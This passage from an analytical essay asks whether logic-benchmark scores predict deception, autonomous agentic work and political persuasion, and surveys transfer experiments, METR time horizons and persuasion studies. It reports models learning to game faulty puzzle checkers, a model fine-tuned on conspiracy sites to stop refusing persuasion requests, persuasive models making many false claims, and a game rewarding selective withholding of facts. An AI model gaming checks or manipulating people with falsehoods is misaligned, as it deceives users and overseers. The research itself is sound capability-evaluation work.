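In the deep world, training a model only to do logic would also make it better at deception and hacking, so a rising logic score would be a warning about both. In the contingent world, the same score would mainly reflect what the developer had trained the model to do. Models could still be dangerous, since developers could train them for every profitable skill and some of those skills are dangerous, but detecting the dangerous skills would require separate tests.

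Epoch considers its second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if improving one ability improved them all. But they might do so even in a fairly deep world if that material were a good way to raise general ability.

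More correlations between scores won't settle whether models have one general ability, because we would expect the same correlations from separate abilities that happen to improve together. A better test is to train one model on a single kind of task and see what else changes. If one general ability lay behind all the scores, the model would improve at everything, whereas if the abilities were entirely separate, it would improve only at that kind of task.

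### Training on logic puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights and knaves, each with three to seven inhabitants. The model attempted each puzzle, a program checked the answer, and training made successful approaches more likely. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight inhabitants rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight inhabitants, more than in any training puzzle, it rose from 1 to 67 per cent.

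The model also got better at competition mathematics, though its training included none. Its score rose by 125 per cent on AIME and by 38 per cent on AMC, an easier competition. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4 to 9 per cent would be a gain of 125 per cent. Xie and colleagues caution that they used a small set of puzzles and that the effect on large-scale mathematics and coding is unknown.

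During training, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. These habits may be what carried over. A model that already knows some mathematics but answers too hastily could gain a lot from them. This would be real transfer, but the model's existing knowledge would limit the gain.

A larger experiment fits this explanation. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used 35 kinds of logic task, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had so far only learned to predict text. The table compares the resulting model with two others built on the same starting model. Alibaba trained one to follow instructions, and the other learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

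| Model | BBEH (logic) | KOR-Bench (logic) | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.3% | 10.9% | 68.6% | 4.5% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 17.5% | 54.7% | 82.2% | 10.0% |
| Trained only on SynLogic | 25.5% | 62.2% | 82.0% | 19.6% |
| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 19.2% | 66.6% | 94.3% | 72.6% |

Logic training improved mathematics scores a good deal compared with the starting model. But ordinary instruction training did just as well on MATH 500, so much of that gain probably came from learning to answer questions properly. The last two rows are more of a problem for the proxy. The model trained on logic scored six points higher on BBEH but 53 points lower on AIME, so using BBEH to choose the model that was better at mathematics would have led to the wrong choice.

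Liu and colleagues also trained one model on mathematics and coding, and another on mathematics, coding and logic, for the same number of steps. Adding logic raised the two logic scores by 10.1 and 6.4 points. It also raised coding by 1.2 points, AIME by 1.3 and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, by 2.3. The gains outside logic are small, but the logic puzzles took up training time that would otherwise have gone to mathematics and code. Since the scores in those two subjects didn't fall, training on the puzzles must have improved skills that are useful outside logic.

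Other experiments found similar limits. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trained a model on a set of puzzle games and reported an average gain of 8.22 per cent in mathematics, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. Scores on the easiest and hardest problems rose very little or fell slightly. *FINEREASON* (2025) found that training on a mixture of puzzles and mathematics produced better mathematics scores than training on either alone.

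### The same mathematics score, different abilities

Mathematics differs from logic, but it is a useful comparison because developers train models so heavily on it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects.

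To find out why, the researchers trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding each right answer, and the other to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
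| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

The two copies were less than four points apart on AIME, but 28 points apart at following instructions. The imitating copy had become much worse at several things it could do before. Two models can evidently score nearly the same on formal reasoning and differ greatly in other abilities, even when they share a starting model and a set of problems.

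Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

After reinforcement it was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. After imitation the figures were 68.6 and −41.2. The positive figures exaggerate how widely the gains spread, because low starting scores inflate relative gains. ACPBench and CoQA, which both started at about 10 per cent, account for well over four-fifths of the reinforced copy's gain in their respective groups. The reinforced copy's ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

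A later paper, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), also found an advantage for reinforcement learning. It trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The models improved on other mathematics benchmarks only at the reinforcement stage.

### Later experiments

Researchers have also asked whether training transfers equally well between subjects in every direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on logic raised accuracy on the paper's logic test to about 97 per cent, while training on the other subjects mostly left it at around 30 per cent. The paper suggests that the text models first learn from contains little logic, so they need specific training in it.

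If logic and science depend on separate abilities, a model could become much better at science without its logic score rising, so a low logic score would offer little reassurance. But the evidence is mixed. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35 per cent but worsened coding performance by 3.23 per cent. Coding should not get worse if a single ability governs all three.

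A developer can raise a model's logic score without making the model itself reason much better. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a model to translate puzzles into formulas and pass them to SAT solvers and similar programs. They report a substantial improvement on kinds of puzzles that were not in its training, taken from Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families. But the solver does much of the deduction, and we have no reason to expect that learning to use one makes a model more persuasive.

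The puzzles can also be faulty. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) had to correct the Enigmata puzzles before using them. The crosswords contained made-up filler letters, and for two other kinds of puzzle the checking program accepted only one stored solution when others were valid. A model trained on such puzzles may learn to guess which answer the checker accepts, and its score will then partly measure that guessing.

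Something other than logic may carry over between agentic tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 coding jobs and compared its work before and after. The trained model implemented the whole specification, kept track of what had to keep working, and based its tests on the requirements instead of its own code. These habits would help with many long tasks, but a short puzzle gives a model little chance to learn or show them.

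Together, the experiments don't exactly fit either of Epoch's worlds. Logic training often improves models' performance in mathematics, which is closely related to logic, but has smaller or less consistent effects on coding and science. The experiments provide no direct evidence about persuasion, because the researchers measured transfer with exams, programming tasks and short questions.

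## Which abilities predict autonomous work

A logic puzzle comes with all its premises, and the solver only has to give an answer. An AI agent asked to fix a bug in a program usually starts with much less information. It has to find the relevant files, run the program to see what fails, keep track of its own changes, notice when a fix breaks something else, and decide when it has finished. It does this through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. Deduction helps at many of these steps, but an agent can deduce perfectly and still fail because it never opened the right file.

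### School maths with the premises hidden

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned GSM8K's school maths problems into search tasks. The researchers separated each question from its premises, wrote a document around each premise, such as a receipt for flour, and put all 32,315 documents into one database. The model was given only the question and had to search the database, which returned five documents at a time. The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could solve when given the right documents, so the arithmetic should have been easy for newer models.

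| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem | Problems where it found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% |

When the prompt included the documents, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 both answered nearly every question correctly. When they had to search, GPT-5 got 67 per cent right and DeepSeek-V3 got 19 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one search per problem, so it often answered without looking anything up.

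Zhu and colleagues told three open models to keep searching each time the models tried to stop, but accuracy rose only slightly. The better models more often went back to a topic they had searched and then left. A tool that encouraged this usually raised accuracy, although for two of the four models it worked no better than telling them to think more.

The original maths problems could not have predicted these differences, because models that solve nearly all of them get nearly the same score. A harder reasoning test would have predicted them better, since o3 and GPT-5 were among the strongest reasoners of 2025, but it would still have misjudged some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was also a strong reasoner, but it made only about three tool calls per problem and scored 38 per cent.

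### How errors compound

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with independent probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If the agent already scores near 100 per cent on a typical logic puzzle benchmark, that improvement would barely change its score. On 200 puzzles, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time makes two mistakes on average, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time usually makes none.

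An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as its ability to avoid them. If an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of its steps leave an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. A reasoning model that rechecks its work on a puzzle practises part of this skill, but an agent also has to recognise errors from what happens after it acts, such as a program crashing in a new place.

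The formula's assumption of independence is wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, each attempt would have had roughly a 50 per cent chance of success, and GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual attempts at a task less than 2 per cent of the time. Many of its failures must have come from something about the particular task. Greater care at each step would not have helped GPT-5 with a task that needed an ability it lacked.

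### Predicting agents' scores from short questions

Developers want to predict how good an agent is without running it, because running it is expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one software repair task from SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A question from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, costs less than a cent.

They collected the results of 14 models on 19 ordinary benchmarks, with about 44,000 questions in all, and on four agentic ones. They then made predictions for each agentic benchmark as follows:

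1. Set one model aside, leaving 13.
2. For each short question, measure how closely the 13 models' results on it track their ranking on the agentic benchmark.
3. Choose 100 questions. Some qualify only because they track the ranking closely. Others must also capture a lot of the overall variation in models' scores, which Song and colleagues measure with a method closely related to principal component analysis.
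4. Fit weights that turn results on these questions into an agentic score, and use them to predict the score of the model set aside.
5. Repeat this for each of the 14 models.

| Agentic benchmark | What the agent does | Rank correlation | Average error | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | answers questions using the web and other tools | 0.79 | 5.8 points | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs software | 0.67 | 2.1 points | 79% |
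| SWE-bench Multimodal | repairs software, with screenshots or diagrams | 0.89 | 2.2 points | 85% |
| SWT-bench | writes tests that expose a fault | 0.89 | 5.1 points | 90% |
| Average | | 0.81 | 3.8 points | 84% |

These are good predictions. All 14 models came out within about a year of each other, so release dates probably explain much less of the agreement than they do in comparisons that go back to GPT-2. We can clearly learn a lot about how well a model will work as an agent from its answers to short questions.

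It is harder to say whether logic provides that information. Song and colleagues label each benchmark with the abilities it requires, but they label 18 of the 19 "reasoning", and none of the selected questions came from the other one. Every selected question therefore counts as reasoning, whether it is about logic, chemistry or the layout of a web page. It is more informative to look at which benchmarks the questions came from.

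| Agentic benchmark | PlanBench | VisualPuzzles | VisualWebBench | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 | 14 | 6 | 3 or fewer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 29 | 34 | 7 or fewer |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 6 | 10 | 2 or fewer |
| SWT-bench | 56 | 5 | 34 | 0 |

LogiQA supplied at most 12 of the 400 selected questions, or 3 per cent, which is about its share of all the candidates. Its questions were therefore no better than average at predicting agentic scores. PlanBench has less than a tenth of the candidate questions but supplied 122 of the 400. Its problems include rearranging stacks of blocks, as in one of Apple's four puzzles, and the solver has to work out how each action changes what is possible next. Together, PlanBench and VisualPuzzles supplied 44 per cent of the selection. Song and colleagues' results therefore support using some puzzles as a proxy for agentic skill, but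 offer little support for using exam questions about logic.

The selection doesn't show that agents use the abilities these questions test. A question could qualify even if good agents tended to get it wrong, because the method counts both negative and positive correlations. With only 14 models and tens of thousands of questions, some questions will also match the ranking by luck. Setting a model aside gives a fairer estimate of the method's accuracy, but many other sets of questions might have worked equally well. Using 25 questions gave an average rank correlation of 0.83, slightly higher than using 100 questions did.

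The software repairs in SWE-bench Verified involve only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions that predict success on them involve pictures. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the picture questions best separate leading models. If so, the questions can predict repair scores without testing a skill that repairs require, just as shoe size predicts children's reading ability because both increase with age.

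All four agentic benchmarks ran on the same scaffold, and three of the four involve software, so these results may not carry over to other work. Song and colleagues also warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model on them, which would raise the model's predicted score without making it a better agent.

### Similar exam scores, different agents

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker links. It compared the scores of models trained only to predict text on MMLU, the maths test GSM8K and the coding test EvalPlus with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had SWE-bench Verified scores that spanned 30 points, and the maths and coding scores were not much better predictors.

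This result and PACE's seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues used whole benchmarks on which the models scored similarly, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation, as in the studies of job performance. Song and colleagues could pick out the few questions that still separated models. Qin and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model answers and acts. If some developers trained for agentic work at that stage and others didn't, no test given before it could have predicted the difference.

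Qin and colleagues' solution was to make short questions from records of successful agents. One type shows a model the first steps of a bug fix and asks it to choose the next. Another asks which lines of a file contain the bug. They report that scores on these questions correlate closely with later performance as an agent. This suggests that a short test can be a good proxy for long tasks, particularly when its questions come from those tasks.

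*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same kind of gap within mathematics. It tests three abilities that an agent needs: "planning" (choosing the next step of a half-finished solution), "feedback" (finding and correcting errors) and "action" (carrying out a single step, such as a calculation).

| Model | AIME 2025 | Planning | Feedback | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
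| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.0 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 84.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

Across the seven models, AIME scores correlate at 0.73 with action, 0.06 with feedback and −0.22 with planning. On these figures, models that are better at competition mathematics tend to be better at carrying out steps, but not at choosing them or noticing when they are wrong. For example, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same AIME score, but Gemini was far better at dealing with errors.

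Those correlations may be unreliable. They come from only seven models, which Kuang and colleagues picked as typical examples. GLM-4.7 got only 43.5 per cent of the isolated calculations right, fewer than Llama 4 Scout. That is hard to believe, since GLM-4.7 solves nearly all of AIME, and it may have calculated correctly but given its answers in the wrong format. The planning test compares each answer with one recorded solution, so a model could lose marks for a sensible step that isn't in that solution. None of the tasks required a model to use tools or act in an environment. Still, the result agrees with the second component in Epoch's analysis of benchmark scores, which also separated agentic work from advanced mathematics.

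### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomous work is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives models the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

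METR then fits a curve for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, α is higher for abler models and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, which is *t* = 2^(α/β).

A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually works several times faster. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The horizon therefore depends on several abilities that short puzzles don't test.

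GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using some much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

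These figures are for tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were again weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding in the November update.

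The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model that could handle two-hour software tasks would manage only one to three minutes of work on a screen. Differences in logical ability can't explain this gap, because the same model does both kinds of work. METR attributes the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. The figures predate the newest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

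The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, even within software. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also mentions an OpenAI result in which models' success did not correlate with the price of a software job, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes.

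### Predicting the time horizon

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether ordinary benchmarks predict METR's horizons. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted a line from this score to the logarithm of the horizon with about 60 per cent of the models, and checked it on the rest. They measured success with

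*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse.

| Predictor | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveBench | below 0 |

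The combined score predicted horizons better than a typical single benchmark, so a logic test on its own would probably predict them less well than a broad collection of tests. LiveBench, which includes a set of reasoning questions, predicted them worse than guessing the average.

However, the figures for single benchmarks are very unreliable. FrontierMath had only about ten models in common with METR's data, so Ho and colleagues checked its prediction on about four. Repairing software closely resembles METR's own tasks, so the bad result for SWE-bench Verified is probably either chance error from a small sample or a sign of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on that benchmark than their general capability would suggest, and Google's did worse.

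The fitted formula gives the horizon in minutes as

exp(3.69*C* − 4.58),

where *C* is the combined score. GPT-4 scored 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes, very close to METR's 4. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The formula can also be applied to a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that trend gives a score of about 3.25 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was available. The formula converts that score to a horizon of roughly 27 hours. METR's result, about a working week, is of the same order of magnitude. But the forecast uses no test results from GPT-6 Astra, only the date. As with the correlations between benchmarks, release dates could explain much of the agreement, so an *R*² of 0.85 doesn't show that the score could be used to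 pick the better agent from two models released at the same time.

PACE is better evidence on that point because it ranked 84 per cent of pairs correctly even though its models were close together in time, but it needed questions chosen for the purpose. A low score across many benchmarks is decent evidence that a single model can't do long software tasks, while a low score on one puzzle is much weaker evidence.

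### Work that lasts for weeks

Some newer tests try to measure performance on long autonomous tasks directly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR. Agents rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and may work without help for weeks. In July 2026, the best model scored 56 per cent. Agents that score this well can keep a large project in order for a long time. But the original program gives them an exact target to copy, which people starting a business or attacking a company don't have.

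Epoch's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. As of July, Epoch had seen little evidence that models improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unstated rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may do better, although learning the rules of a short game is easier than improving one's strategy from one long game to the next. Unrelated logic puzzles can't measure the ability to learn from experience, because nothing learned from one puzzle is needed for the next. An agent working alone for months would need this ability whenever its first approach failed.

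## Which abilities predict persuasion

Skill at logic might have little to do with persuasion, since a listener can reject a valid argument and accept a bad one, but there are reasons to expect a link. Mercier and Sperber think that human reasoning evolved for argument. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), language models tend to argue in a reasoned style, relying mainly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, whereas people lean more on emotion and social pressure. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which emotional messages from models seemed less persuasive than messages that stressed logical reasoning.

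But an argument can sound logical without being valid. Experiments that measure how much models change people's minds are better evidence, because they let us compare more persuasive models with less persuasive ones.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model that has instructions to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect, in percentage points, is

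effect = average final rating (persuaded group) − average final rating (control group).

Researchers need the control group because ratings can change even when nobody argues. An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move, so the effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Other experiments measure whether people follow advice or give money, or how convincing they find a message. The last measure is the weakest, since someone can admire an argument without changing their mind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. But the results varied a great deal, and the models ranged from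 GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since become more persuasive than people.

### Size and training

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is one of the largest studies of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and talking with it shifted them by 2.9 points more than that.

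Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of 1.59 points, so

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power).

Doubling the computing power would add about half a point, and each further point would take more than four times as much as the last. Returns to model size also diminished sharply in a 2024 experiment in which people read single messages from 24 models.

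Hackenburg and colleagues found that size had the clearest effect on persuasion among open models that they had trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable gain from size among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The table shows four of the company-trained models, with rough estimates of computing power.

| Model | Computing power, relative to GPT-4o | Effect |
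|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training. In a head-to-head comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, more than the 3.19 points the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This is strong evidence against using size to predict persuasion, but weaker evidence against using logical reasoning, because OpenAI's extra training may also have improved GPT-4o's reasoning.

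Training a model specifically to persuade is a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind the most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models and made the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A logic test of Llama alone would not have predicted that. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so Llama's result depended partly on a much more capable model.

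Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, added almost nothing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for another version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained in three stages. The first stage used conspiracy websites, so that the model would stop refusing requests to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. Five groups, totaling 835 Americans, read texts on ten political issues from the model at one of the three stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source.

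Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments raised the average change of opinion by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. If the changes follow bell curves, a random reader of the imitation-stage texts would move further than a random reader of the conspiracy-stage texts about 58 per cent of the time. The last stage added only 0.03 standard deviations, and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text. Imitation may have helped here because a model just trained on conspiracy websites was easy to improve, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started from an ordinary chatbot. The experiment measured how much each stage of training added to persuasion, but not whether the model got better at reasoning or at understanding its readers.

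### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The simplest prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", had an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.60 points. Two strategies did worse than the simplest prompt: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Personalising the conversation, by giving the model information about the listener or training it on such information, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

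Providing a lot of information therefore helped these models persuade people more than the other strategies did, and the strategies that depend most on understanding the individual helped little. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a persuasion gain of about 0.3 points. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

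Many of those claims were false. The share rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent when researchers gave the newer GPT-4o the information prompt. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive lowered its accuracy by about 13 points, and choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

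In these conversations, a false claim seems to have helped persuade people about as much as a true one. A model could therefore become more persuasive by adding false claims, whereas a single false premise in a logical proof is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported.

### Debaters and fundraisers

If skill in argument is what persuades people, champion debaters should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by some of the same researchers, tested this with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

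| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 12.9 points |

The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

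The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than the general public, so argumentative skill probably helps, although their research time would have helped too. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Supplying relevant material quickly therefore helped the AI at least as much as training and preparation helped the debaters, and logic puzzles don't measure that ability. But even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, so speed alone can't explain its persuasiveness.

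### Models in a different order

How much facts matter may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments about immigration and the minimum wage. It used the same information prompt as the British experiments but measured the share of people who took the model's side, so its points aren't comparable with the ones above. The table shows the second experiment, from November 2025.

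| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points | 11.8 points |

The information prompt gave no overall advantage, and it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. A logic score ranks each model only once, but GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. These figures have standard errors of two to five points, so some of the reordering could be chance. The gap between Claude and Grok is less likely to be chance. On the minimum wage, Claude moved 16.7 per cent of people and Grok 10.7 per cent, with standard errors of 1.4 points.

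Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, even though its developer, xAI, had reported a score of 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning and knowledge. That was about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. The exam isn't a pure logic test, but the result is a reason not to infer persuasiveness from scores on difficult questions with checkable answers.

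Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute models' greater persuasiveness to general gains in capability. In their first experiment, all four models were more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement on immigration, whereas an earlier study with an older Claude found no difference between chatbots and advertisements. This supports using logical reasoning to predict persuasiveness across model generations, but within a single generation it would have predicted Grok's persuasiveness poorly.

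### Finding out what people want

A good persuader might also need theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal can raise or lower three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The target of the persuasion prefers the proposal with the highest value of

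*U* = *v*₁*e*₁ + *v*₂*e*₂ + *v*₃*e*₃,

where *v* is 1 for something the target likes, −1 for something it dislikes and 0 if it doesn't care, and *e* is 1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target currently prefers C and values development speed, AI safety and trust. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, A gains a point, C loses one, and the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B would increase both speed and trust, B gains two points and the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold those about B.

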